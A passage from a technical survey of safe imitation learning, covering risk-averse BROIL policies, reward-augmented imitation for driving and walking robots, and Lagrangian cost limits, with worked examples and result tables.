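where the mean and the CVaR are both over the posterior. The CVaR is therefore the average cost under the worst fraction $q$ of cost functions, not of trajectories. With $\lambda=1$ the learner ignores risk, and with $\lambda=0$ it considers only the tail.

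If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its mean cost is $6-p$ and its CVaR for the worst tenth of outcomes is $6+44p$. The shortcut is better only if $\lambda$ is above $44/45$, or about 0.98.

### Total cost or regret

Brown and colleagues also offer a version that replaces $J_c(\pi)$ with the *regret* $J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)$, the learner's extra cost compared with the expert's. Using regret can reverse the decision when the expert's cost is uncertain.

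Suppose a learner can cross six white tiles, or two white tiles and a red one. The expert started somewhere with no shortcut and crossed six white tiles. Two cost functions are equally probable:

| Cost of a tile | Six white tiles | Shortcut through red | Shortcut's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| White 1, red 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| White 3, red 4 | 18 | 10 | −8 |

The worst-case total cost is 18 for the white route and 10 for the shortcut, so a learner with $\lambda=0$ and $q=0.5$ takes the shortcut if it judges routes by total cost. If it judges them by regret, it stays on the white route, which is never worse than the expert's, because the shortcut's cost could be 4 higher than the expert's. The regret version treats departures from the expert's behaviour as risky, which makes sense if the expert is competent.

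### Why this version is easier to optimise

For any one cost function, the expected cost $J_c$ is linear in the occupancy measure $\rho$. With $N$ sampled cost functions $c_i$ that have probabilities $p_i$, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the whole problem into a linear program:

$$\min_{\rho\ge0,\;\nu,\;z\ge0}\;\lambda\sum_i p_i J_i(\rho) + (1-\lambda)\Big(\nu+\frac1q\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

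subject to $z_i\ge J_i(\rho)-\nu$ for each cost function and, for each state $s$,

$$p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{x,b}\rho(x,b)\,P(s\,|\,x,b)=\sum_a\rho(s,a).$$

The variable $z_i$ is the excess of $J_i$ over the threshold $\nu$. In the last condition, $x$ and $b$ are the previous state and action. The condition requires the visits to a state to equal the runs that start there, with probability $p_0(s)$, plus the discounted arrivals at later steps. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the policy. (The paper's appendix prints the tail term with the wrong sign, which would leave the program without a finite solution. The main text has it right.)

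A policy with memory cannot improve on this solution, because the objective depends only on the occupancy measure, and every policy has the same occupancy measure as some memoryless policy. This argument does not hold for the CVaR over trajectories, which is therefore harder to optimise. For instance, when Lazzati and Metelli extend return distribution matching to an expert whose cost function is one of several candidates, their policy has to track a separate running total for each candidate.

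Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. For a grid of similar size, they cite two hours for an earlier method that optimised CVaR over trajectories with a known reward. Their two minutes exclude sampling the cost functions, which is often slower because it requires solving a decision problem for each candidate.

### Two small tests

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on the problem of when a factory should replace machine parts. Neglecting a machine costs little on average, but the cost distribution has a long tail that grows with the machine's age. They drew 2,000 cost functions from the prior and set $q=0.01$. With $\lambda=1$, the policy never replaced anything. With $\lambda=0$, it always replaced parts in the oldest of four age groups and sometimes did so in the middle two. Replacing parts at random is a hedge,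 because neglect is very expensive under some cost functions and replacement is expensive under others.

The other test used a grid of white and red cells. The single demonstration stayed on white cells and did not cover the starting area. With $\lambda=0$ and $q=0.05$, the total-cost version took a shortcut through one red cell, while the regret version avoided red cells. Two earlier methods, one risk-neutral and one that optimizes for the worst possible cost function, produced erratic policies because they were designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each type of cell.

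BROIL beat both methods on average cost and CVaR, but this is weak evidence because Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against. The comparison shows that the optimiser works but doesn't test whether the posterior was right.

### The policy-gradient version

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues removed both requirements by following a gradient instead:

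$$\nabla_\theta = \sum_i p_i\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{q}\,\mathbf{1}\{J_i\ge\nu\}\Big)\nabla_\theta J_i.$$

In each iteration, the algorithm runs the policy, computes the cost of every run under each of the $N$ cost functions, and gives extra weight to the cost functions under which the policy does badly. It finds $\nu$ exactly by trying each of the $N$ expected costs, so $\nu$ cannot lag behind as it might in RAIL. Every run contributes to the gradient even when $q$ is small, because the tail consists of cost functions rather than runs.

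In one test with a known prior, a robot could cross a grey area that was slightly beneficial on average but carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. The robot crossed it when $\lambda$ was high and went around it when $\lambda$ was low. Training became unstable near $\lambda=0$, where the policy had a worse mean and CVaR than the policy for $\lambda=0.2$. In general, $\lambda$ made little difference unless $q$ was below 0.2.

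Javed and colleagues then inferred the posterior from pairs of demonstrations with a label for the better one. These are the litter-collecting and Reacher tasks on which RAIL did poorly:

| Method | Litter collected | Steps in grey zone | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
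| Mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Policy-gradient BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The Reacher experiment produced the situation in the shortcut example. No demonstration entered the uncertain region, so its inferred value ranged from very bad to very good. The mean was slightly positive, so the policy trained on the mean often entered the region. BROIL avoided it and still reached the target.

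On the litter task, BROIL also improved ordinary performance. The better demonstrations happened to spend more time in the central white area, so some of the inferred rewards favoured staying there. Others penalized staying there, so a policy that had to do well under both kinds collected litter instead. In the video game Boxing, BROIL landed 23.9 more hits than it took, compared with 1.7 for the best alternative.

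These gains are large, but Javed and colleagues reported them at the best $\lambda$ for each task (0.8 for litter and 0.3 for Boxing), which a user could not identify without the true score. A separate run on the litter task, in the appendix, collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey zone instead of 0.1. The posterior consisted of only 20 sampled reward functions, so with $q=0.05$ the "tail" was a single function, and the method combined the average over all 20 with the worst one.

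### Does hedging help when the posterior is good?

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces QVIRL, a method that reduces the computation needed to find the posterior over rewards. QVIRL learns a probability distribution over the long-run values of actions and derives the rewards from it in one step, without solving a decision problem for each candidate reward function. It can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games.

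The experiment tested risk-averse policies on 100 random grids of 64 cells, with five short demonstrations per grid. The table gives returns, so higher is better. Under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The reference posterior comes from a slow but accurate sampling method, and the last two columns give every policy's score on it. AVRIL is an earlier fast approximation.

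| Posterior used | Policy optimises | True return | Mean over reference posterior | Worst tenth of reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Reference | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the reference posterior, hedging improved the tail by 2.2 points, less than the standard error of either figure, and lowered the average by 4.4 points. With QVIRL, it improved the tail by 0.7 points and lowered the average by 16.8. Hedging helped greatly only with AVRIL, whose posterior was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of cells. Hedging may therefore be most useful when the inference is poor, although these grids had no rare, catastrophic tiles, which would favour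 caution.

The policy that was best under the true reward scored only −4.1 in the worst tenth of the reference posterior, because it did not avoid cells that the demonstrations gave little information about. A bad tail score can therefore come from uncertainty about the reward rather than real danger.

Bajgar and colleagues also illustrate their method with a shortcut across one unknown tile. The shortcut was worth 8.0 on average and the detour 5.2. When they instead maximised the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the robot took the detour.

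### What hedging over cost functions leaves out

BROIL averages over the random variation between runs before it measures risk, so it can still miss a rare crash. A combined objective could treat each pairing of a cost function with a run as one outcome. The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes a CVaR objective that covers both random variation and uncertainty about the environment, but reports that it is intractable to compute.

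A posterior that omits the true cost function is a more serious problem. CVaR protects against probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to $1/q$, but it gives no protection if the probability is zero. In the shortcut example with $q=0.1$, the detour has the better CVaR only if the learner gives the costly tile a probability above 1.2%. In the litter task, the rewards depended on three features, so the learner could not have assigned probability to any other danger. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

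Some methods use no probabilities and plan for the worst cost function in a set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, minimise the largest loss across all reward functions that fit the feedback. If the loss is regret against the best route, the robot should take the shortcut with probability 0.12, which limits its expected regret to 5.28 whether the tile's cost is 0 or 50. This worst-case regret measures how much the ambiguity matters for the task, and if it is too high, the learner needs more feedback.

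*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a hand-written reward and considers all rewards that have a given correlation with it on the states and actions of a reference policy. Its guarantee covers only policies that stay within those states and actions, because the true reward could be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. If the demonstrator is the reference policy, that restriction rules out the untouched tile, however small the risk. Both approaches still assume that the true reward is in the set of rewards they consider.

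A learner can also ask for more informative demonstrations. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) start each demonstration from the state where it should reveal most about the learner's regret, and aim for a policy whose regret is small with high posterior probability. They prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations for finite problems in which the learner knows the transitions and the expert's reliability. In the shortcut example, a demonstration that revealed the tile's cost would let the robot cross when the tile has no cost and go around otherwise, which would reduce the mean cost from 5 to 0.6, with a worst case of 6.

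## Adding penalties to the imitation objective

Hedging over cost functions makes sense when the demonstrator's goals are unclear, but some of them are often obvious. For example, a car should not hit anything or leave the road, however ambiguous the demonstrations are. *Reward augmentation* adds such knowledge to the imitation objective as a hand-written reward or penalty with a fixed weight.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, add a reward $r(s)$ for each state to GAIL's objective:

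$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]-\lambda_0\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s)]-\lambda_2 H(\pi).$$

The constant $\lambda_0$ sets the weight of the reward relative to imitation. (InfoGAIL also has a term that makes the policy learn several distinguishable driving styles.) A penalty $p(s)$ is a negative reward, so the policy's cost for each step becomes $\log D(s,a)+\lambda_0\,p(s)$. The discriminator's training objective stays the same because the penalty term does not depend on $D$.

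Li and colleagues give two reasons for the extra term. A policy that only imitates is limited by the expert's ability, and a few rules about what to avoid are much easier to write than a complete reward function for driving. The term can interfere with imitation, although they say it does not. In the earlier example, the expert brakes hard in one run in ten. If hard braking carries a weighted penalty of 0.43, the best policy (ignoring entropy) brakes hard in one run in 20. A penalty of 1.75 lowers the rate to one in 100, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to about one in 1,000. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, because $\log D$ for hard braking falls without limit as the learner's rate approaches zero.

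Unlike RAIL's risk term, a penalty also reduces behavior that is common in the expert's runs. If the expert braked hard in 90% of runs, a penalty of 2.8 would bring the learner's rate down to 5%.

Li and colleagues tested their method in a racing simulator, with camera images as input and 20 human runs as demonstrations. They added a reward that encouraged the car to drive faster. The policy covered an average distance of 1,227 with the reward and 1,124 without it, compared with 1,204 for the human driver. This gain is unsurprising because distance is close to what the reward measures, and it is not evidence about safety. In two other experiments, the car received a constant reward for every step. This acts as a collision penalty, because a crash ends the run and the car receives no later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 1 per step, a crash can reduce the discounted return by up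 to 100.

### The difference from reward shaping

Reward augmentation is easy to confuse with *potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to speed up learning without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the cost of each step. Over a long run, all terms but the first cancel:

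$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. Suppose the potential is 10 at the edge of the road and 0 in the middle of the lane. Without discounting, a car that drifts to the edge loses 10 and gets 10 back when it returns. The learner finds out sooner that it is drifting, but a policy that was best without the penalty is still best.

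Penalties in reward augmentation are meant to change which policy is best, and they can do so because nothing later cancels them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the 1999 paper as their source for reward augmentation, but its guarantee that the best policy stays the same does not apply to their penalties, which do not cancel out.

### What the demonstrations and the penalty each supply

Lu and colleagues combined imitation with a safety reward in their 2022 Waymo study, using more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their policy maximises

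$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The second term is behavioural cloning. The reward $R$ covers only safety. It is zero in normal driving and negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. The policy therefore has to learn from the demonstrations how to merge, how fast to take a bend and where to go. In situations that the demonstrations do not cover, the reward is the main source of guidance.

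The table compares policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the scenes. A failure is a ten-second scene in which the vehicle collides or leaves the road, and route progress is the distance it covers relative to the human driver.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Variant of GAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
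| Safety reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning and safety reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

With the safety reward alone, the policy swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered much less ground. Combining the reward with imitation worked best in the hardest scenes, but across all scenes it did no better than the GAIL variant, which had no penalty. This fits the idea that a penalty helps most where good demonstrations are scarce.

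### Reward-augmented imitation learning for driving

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted realistic simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. GAIL policies caused too many collisions, left the road and braked too hard when many of them shared a motorway. The 2019 method starts from a *forbidden set* $U$ of state-action pairs and requires that the policy never enter it. Training replaces this requirement with a penalty $r$:

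$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[D(s,a)]+r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{1}_U].$$

Here $D$ is a critic that gives high scores to the expert's pairs, and $\mathbf{1}_U$ is 1 inside the forbidden set and 0 elsewhere. All vehicles use the same policy, but each acts on its own observations.

The penalty has a binary and a smooth version, both scaled by a constant $R$:

| Event | Binary penalty | Smooth penalty |
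|---|---|---|
| Collision | $R$ on contact | $R$ on contact |
| Leaving the road | $R$ from 0.1 m beyond the edge | Rises from 0 at 0.5 m inside the edge to $R$ |
| Hard braking | $R/2$ from a deceleration of 3 m/s² | Rises from 0 at 2 m/s² to $R/2$ at 3 m/s² |

If several events happen at once, only the largest penalty counts. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) explain the smooth version in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A binary penalty applies only once the car is off the road, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier action caused this. The smooth version also applies a small penalty near the edge of the road, as a warning.

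In a search over values from 0 to 5,000, the best $R$ was 2,000 for the binary penalty and 1,000 for the smooth one. These values are very large if the 2020 paper adds the penalty after rescaling the critic's scores to mean zero and variance one. A single collision would then outweigh a change of 1,000 or more standard deviations in the imitation score, so the penalty would come close to a ban on collisions.

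The baseline was PS-GAIL (*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, 2018), a version of GAIL that trains one shared policy for many vehicles. Training used the first 15 minutes of recorded traffic on a Californian motorway, and testing used the remaining 30. In each test, the simulator loaded a recorded scene, and the learned policy controlled 100 of the vehicles for 20 seconds.

With the penalties, vehicles collided less, spent less time off the road and braked hard less often than with PS-GAIL. The smooth version significantly reduced off-road driving and hard braking. Both papers show these results only in charts.

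The three penalized measures improved, as expected, but the improvement in unpenalized measures is more informative. Lane changes per vehicle, the time gap to the vehicle in front and the distribution of speeds all moved closer to the human data. Throughout the 20 seconds, vehicles also stayed closer to the positions, speeds and lane offsets of the drivers they replaced. This is probably because one collision or swerve disturbs the surrounding traffic, so preventing it makes the behavior of many other vehicles more realistic too.

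Policy selection may have exaggerated the gains. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained three policies for each setting and kept the one that performed best in the training environment. They could choose among many values of $R$ for the penalty methods, which gave those methods more chances of a lucky training run than PS-GAIL had.

### The convergence theorem and what it leaves out

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also prove that the forbidden set does not prevent the training process from converging. The theorem assumes that the critic and the policy can represent any function, that the critic reaches its optimum in every iteration, and that each policy update improves the objective. Training then converges to the permitted occupancy measure with the smallest squared distance from the expert's:

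$$\min_{\rho}\int\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\big)^2\,ds\,da\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(s,a)=0\ \text{ for all }(s,a)\in U.$$

The proof relies on convexity. If two occupancy measures are zero on $U$, any mixture of them is also zero on $U$, whatever the shape of $U$. Adding the restriction to a convex problem therefore leaves it convex, so the earlier convergence result for the unrestricted problem still applies.

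Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold exactly in practice. The algorithm also departs from the theorem by using a fixed penalty instead of a strict ban. The method is meant to minimise the Wasserstein distance, which needs a smooth critic, but the squared distance comes from a critic with no smoothness requirement. It may also be impossible to avoid $U$ altogether, for example if a recorded scene starts with a car so close to the one in front that it has to brake hard.

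If the expert never enters the forbidden set, the best permitted policy copies the expert exactly. If the expert does enter it, the learner cannot copy that part of the behaviour, an effect the paper calls truncation. Suppose that, in a single decision, the expert brakes gently with probability 0.6, moderately with 0.3 and hard with 0.1, and that hard braking is forbidden. The closest permitted policy brakes gently with probability 0.65 and moderately with 0.35. The 0.1 from hard braking is split equally between the other two options, even though the expert brakes gently twice as often as moderately. In a longer task, truncation can also change which states the learner reaches afterwards.

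Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect demonstrations to normally avoid the forbidden set, as when recorded vehicles stay on the road. This is less plausible for hard braking. The 2020 paper notes that a GAIL policy controlling a single vehicle matched the human data well except that it braked hard too rarely. The human drivers therefore did sometimes brake hard, and a penalty teaches simulated drivers not to. Avoiding hard braking would suit a real car, but it makes simulated traffic too easy a test.

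### Imitation first, penalties second

Most recent driving systems first train a policy by imitation and then improve it by reinforcement learning with penalties. The second stage must preserve what the policy learned from people.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines penalties with imitation by alternating reinforcement learning steps with imitation steps on human driving. The car practises in photorealistic reconstructions of risky real scenes. It receives a penalty, and the run ends, if it hits a moving vehicle or a fixed obstacle, or if its position or heading deviates too far from that of the recorded driver. The last two penalties enforce imitation as much as safety. They also serve a practical purpose, because the reconstructed images become unreliable after such an event. Gao and colleagues report a collision rate one third that of imitation-only methods.

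*DriveMLP* (2026) goes further and bases its whole reward on how closely the car follows the expert's position and speed. It adds a fixed penalty for leaving the region where that comparison is meaningful.

Another way is to penalize the distance between the new policy and the imitation policy $\pi_0$, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single decision with penalties $p(a)$ and a weight $\beta$ on the divergence, the best policy is

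$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{-p(a)/\beta}.$$

In the braking example, a very large penalty on hard braking leaves gentle and moderate braking with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, the same two-to-one ratio as before. An action that $\pi_0$ never takes still has zero probability, even if it would be useful.

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with $\beta=0.02$ for a planner that picks one of 8,192 short trajectories derived from recorded driving. The reward for each step is progress along the route multiplied by a score for staying centred on it, minus up to 1 for straying between one and four metres sideways, and minus 1 for a collision, leaving the road or crossing its boundary, any of which ends the run. In a single decision, a penalty of 1 with this $\beta$ would reduce an action's relative probability by a factor of $e^{50}$, so the divergence does little to preserve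 dangerous habits that the planner learned from people and mostly preserves its choices between actions with nearly equal rewards.

A third method limits how much the second stage can change. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) freezes a model that learned to drive from about 3.1 million examples and trains a small policy to adjust its planned path and speed. The reward is progress along the route, scaled down for minor infractions, minus a hard penalty for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign, any of which ends the run. The table gives results on 36 simulated routes of one to two kilometres, each with several dangerous situations.

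| Training | Routes completed successfully | Average share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% | 21% |
| Then 10 million steps of reinforcement learning | 0% | 17% |
| Then 40 million steps | 14% | 33% |
| Then 100 million steps | 25% | 47% |

The gain is large, but it took 100 million steps of training in simulation, and the policy still failed on three quarters of the routes. A shorter run with smaller batches made the policy worse than imitation alone.

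The improvement was also uneven. On a second benchmark with shorter routes, Shi and colleagues compare their method with SimLingo, an imitation-only system built on the same underlying model. Overall success rose only from 67.3% with SimLingo to 68.2% with their method. The score for giving way rose from 53 to 69, but the score for obeying traffic signs fell from 83 to 68 and the one for emergency braking from 88 to 83. Surprisingly, the traffic-sign score fell even though running a red light or stop sign carries a hard penalty, so penalizing violations of a rule evidently does not guarantee that the policy gets better at following it.

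In *MindDrive* (2025), a collision penalty alone raised the success rate by 1.4 percentage points over imitation. A penalty for ignoring stop signs helped considerably more, probably because stopping is one of the named manoeuvres the policy chooses from, so the penalty directly affects that choice.

Some penalties can be computed without the robot crashing, even in simulation. For a small navigating robot, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) draws 16 candidate paths from an imitation policy and checks them against a map built from the robot's current depth image. Each path's penalty is 5 times the share of its points that lie inside an obstacle. The penalty covers only obstacles that the camera can see.

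### Walking robots

In research on humanoid robots, the hand-written reward usually defines the task, and imitation supplies the style. *TAGA* (2026), for instance, trains on

$$\tilde r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{env}}+\eta\, r_t^{\mathrm{AMP}}.$$

The first term rewards walking at the commanded speed and includes safety penalties. The second, called an *adversarial motion prior*, comes from a discriminator trained on recordings of human movement, much as in GAIL. *DAMP* (2026) uses a similar weighted sum, as does *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026), which penalizes falls and energy use and has a separate discriminator for getting up after a fall.

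The style term can make a robot less safe. People walking on flat ground don't hold out their arms for balance, so a discriminator trained on recordings of them discourages a robot from holding out its arms on a narrow beam. *T-GMP* (Guo, Hu et al., 2026) addresses this by giving the discriminator a map of the terrain and comparing the robot's movements with ones suited to that terrain. It also adds a penalty for placing a foot badly, which increases steeply as the toe approaches a step and applies when part of the sole hangs over an edge.

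The penalty helped most on descending stairs, where it raised the success rate from 85.9% to 93.8%. On the other six terrains, it added 0 to 2.7 percentage points. A standard motion prior, without the terrain map or the foot penalty, succeeded on 82.6% of descents, compared with 85.6% for a robot trained without demonstrations. These results come from simulation, although Guo and colleagues also ran their policy on a full-size robot.

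### Hazards that the penalties miss

A penalty protects only against hazards the designer thought of. Lim and colleagues warn that their planner can run a red light because its training labels omit the state of traffic lights. The human drivers in the recordings presumably stopped at most red lights, but the planner cannot reliably learn this by imitation when the safety and progress labels do not distinguish red lights from green ones.

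Penalizing some hazards can also push a policy towards others. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the GAIL variant and 40 of their combined method by cause. Scrapes along the side of the car fell from 16 to 8 and excursions off the road from 8 to 2, but collisions after entering the wrong lane or merging badly rose from 0 to 7. Because the samples are the same size, these counts show how the mix of failures changed, not how often each kind happened. The change is consistent with a reward that covers distance to vehicles and road edges but ignores lanes.

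Unequal penalties can cause a similar problem. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), a simulated car penalized more for collisions than for leaving the road learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding collisions. Giving both events the same penalty $R$, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues do, removes this incentive.

The braking penalty could make an emergency stop score worse than a crash. The simulator takes ten steps per second, so a one-second stop with the binary penalty incurs a total of $10\times R/2=5R$, whereas a collision would incur only $R$ if it ended the run and was penalized once. An event's total penalty therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as how bad it is.

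### Policies that become too timid

When a policy is penalized for collisions, its safest option is often not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) includes a baseline trained without imitation, whose reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. This baseline settled on a speed close to zero. *WorldRFT* (2025) uses the same reward, but starts from a policy trained on human driving and penalizes the KL divergence from it. A policy that stopped moving would differ greatly from the starting policy, so the KL penalty discourages stopping, as a reward for progress would.

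Imitation does not always stop penalties from making a policy too cautious. In Waymo's experiments, the combined policy covered 88% of the human driver's distance, compared with 98% for cloning. This caution may have caused some of the remaining collisions, because the other vehicles replay recorded movements and cannot react to a car that is slower than the original, whereas some real drivers would brake. In the sample of 40 failures, 15 were collisions in which another vehicle hit the car after it had departed from the recording, compared with 6 for the GAIL variant.

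*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) adds an explicit reward for progress. A run earns the share of the route completed if there is no collision and −1 if there is one. Suppose normal driving completes the route unless it has a collision, which happens with probability $q_c$, while crawling completes 80% of the route safely. Normal driving then earns $1-2q_c$ on average and crawling earns 0.8, so crawling is better only if $q_c$ is above 10%. With a collision penalty of 10 instead of 1, crawling is better if $q_c$ is above about 1.8%. Without the progress reward, crawling is better whenever $q_c$ is above zero.

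Lu and colleagues found that a small progress reward let their policy cover much more ground without a major loss of safety, while a large one made it less safe. They still had to choose the weights by trial and error, and suggested that future work enforce safety as an explicit constraint instead.

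## Limits on cost during imitation

With a penalty, designers have to guess which weight will make a policy safe enough. With a limit, they state how much harm is acceptable, and training has to find a policy that stays below it. The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, a decision problem with a safety cost $g(s,a)$ that is separate from the objective, and a limit $b$ on the total of that cost. In imitation learning, the objective is to resemble the expert, so adding a limit to GAIL gives

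$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s,a)]\le b.$$

A simulator or sensor provides $g$ at every step, so the learner does not have to infer it. For example, $g$ might be 1 whenever the car is too close to another vehicle and 0 otherwise.

### Four kinds of limit

The condition above restricts only the average over many runs. Other limits restrict how often violations happen, how bad the worst runs are, or what may happen at any single step. With $C$ for the total safety cost of a run, the four main kinds are:

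| Limit on | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le b$ |
| Probability of a violation | $P_\pi(\text{at least one unsafe step})\le\delta$ |
| CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C)\le b$ |
| Every step | No unsafe step in any run, with probability 1 |

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses the engineering term *chance constraint* for a limit on probability, and points out that this amounts to a limit on the VaR.

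Suppose a car incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends within a metre of another vehicle. Over 100 trips, policy A does this for ten seconds in each of 4 trips, and policy B does it for one second in each of 40. Neither does it in the remaining trips.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe seconds per trip | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability of an unsafe second | 4% | 40% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of trips | 8 | 1 |
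| Ever unsafe? | Yes | Yes |

Both policies satisfy a limit of 0.5 on expected cost, but neither satisfies a limit that forbids any unsafe seconds. Only policy A would satisfy a limit of 5% on the probability of a violation, and only policy B would satisfy a limit of 5 on the CVaR.

Some limits imply others. A CVaR limit of $b$ also keeps the expected cost at or below $b$, and at most a fraction $q$ of runs can then cost more than $b$. An expected-cost limit can also guarantee a low probability of violations, because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. To guarantee a probability of at most 5% this way, the expected number of unsafe seconds must be at most 0.05.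 Policy A's expected number is eight times that, although its actual probability of a violation is only 4%. The probability and the expected number are equal if a run ends at the first violation, since the number of violations is then either zero or one.

A cap on the total cost of every single run falls between the CVaR limit and the every-step limit. *Saute RL* (2022) describes it as much stronger than limits on the average or the CVaR. Wachi and colleagues show that if the policy tracks its remaining budget, this cap is equivalent to an every-step limit under which no step's cost may exceed what is left. The policy therefore needs the same kind of memory as in return distribution matching.

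### Lagrangian GAIL

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset*, give GAIL a limit on expected cost that the user chooses in advance. Their algorithm, Lagrangian GAIL, turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_\pi\max_{D,\,\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D)]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s,a)]-b\big)-\beta H(\pi).$$

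For a fixed $\lambda$, this is reward augmentation, and the policy's cost for each step is $\log D+\lambda g$. The difference is that training also updates the weight. If $J$ is the average total cost of the latest runs and $\eta$ is a learning rate, the update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(J-b)\big).$$

The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it, but never drops below zero. In the earlier braking example, a limit of one hard-braking run in 20 would bring the weight to about 0.43. A designer using a fixed penalty would have to find that value by trial and error.

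Because the cost limit does not come from the demonstrations, Cheng and colleagues can use the same expert data to train policies for several limits. They tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots have to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The method requires running the policy and observing the costs, but it does not need a model of the dynamics.

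However, the limit may be impossible to meet, in which case the multiplier keeps growing and imitation matters less and less. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) points out that in methods that require a minimum estimated return, feasibility can also change during training because the estimate changes.

### Violations during training

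A multiplier takes time to rise, and the policy can exceed the limit in the meantime. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing such methods with a hard safety filter, and notes that physical systems often need additional safeguards during training and use.

The multiplier also tends to overshoot. It adds up past violations, so it is at its highest just when the cost has come back down to the limit. The policy then keeps becoming more cautious until the cost has been far enough below the limit, for long enough, to lower the multiplier, after which the cost can rise above the limit again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this way of updating the multiplier as integral control. They add a term that reacts to the current violation and another that reacts to how fast the cost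 is changing. These terms damp the oscillation, and they improved results in Safety Gym.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as widely recognised, even for a single multiplier. It is worse when a neural network assigns a different multiplier to each state, partly because the network can generalise from a hazard to the safe region next to it and penalise both.

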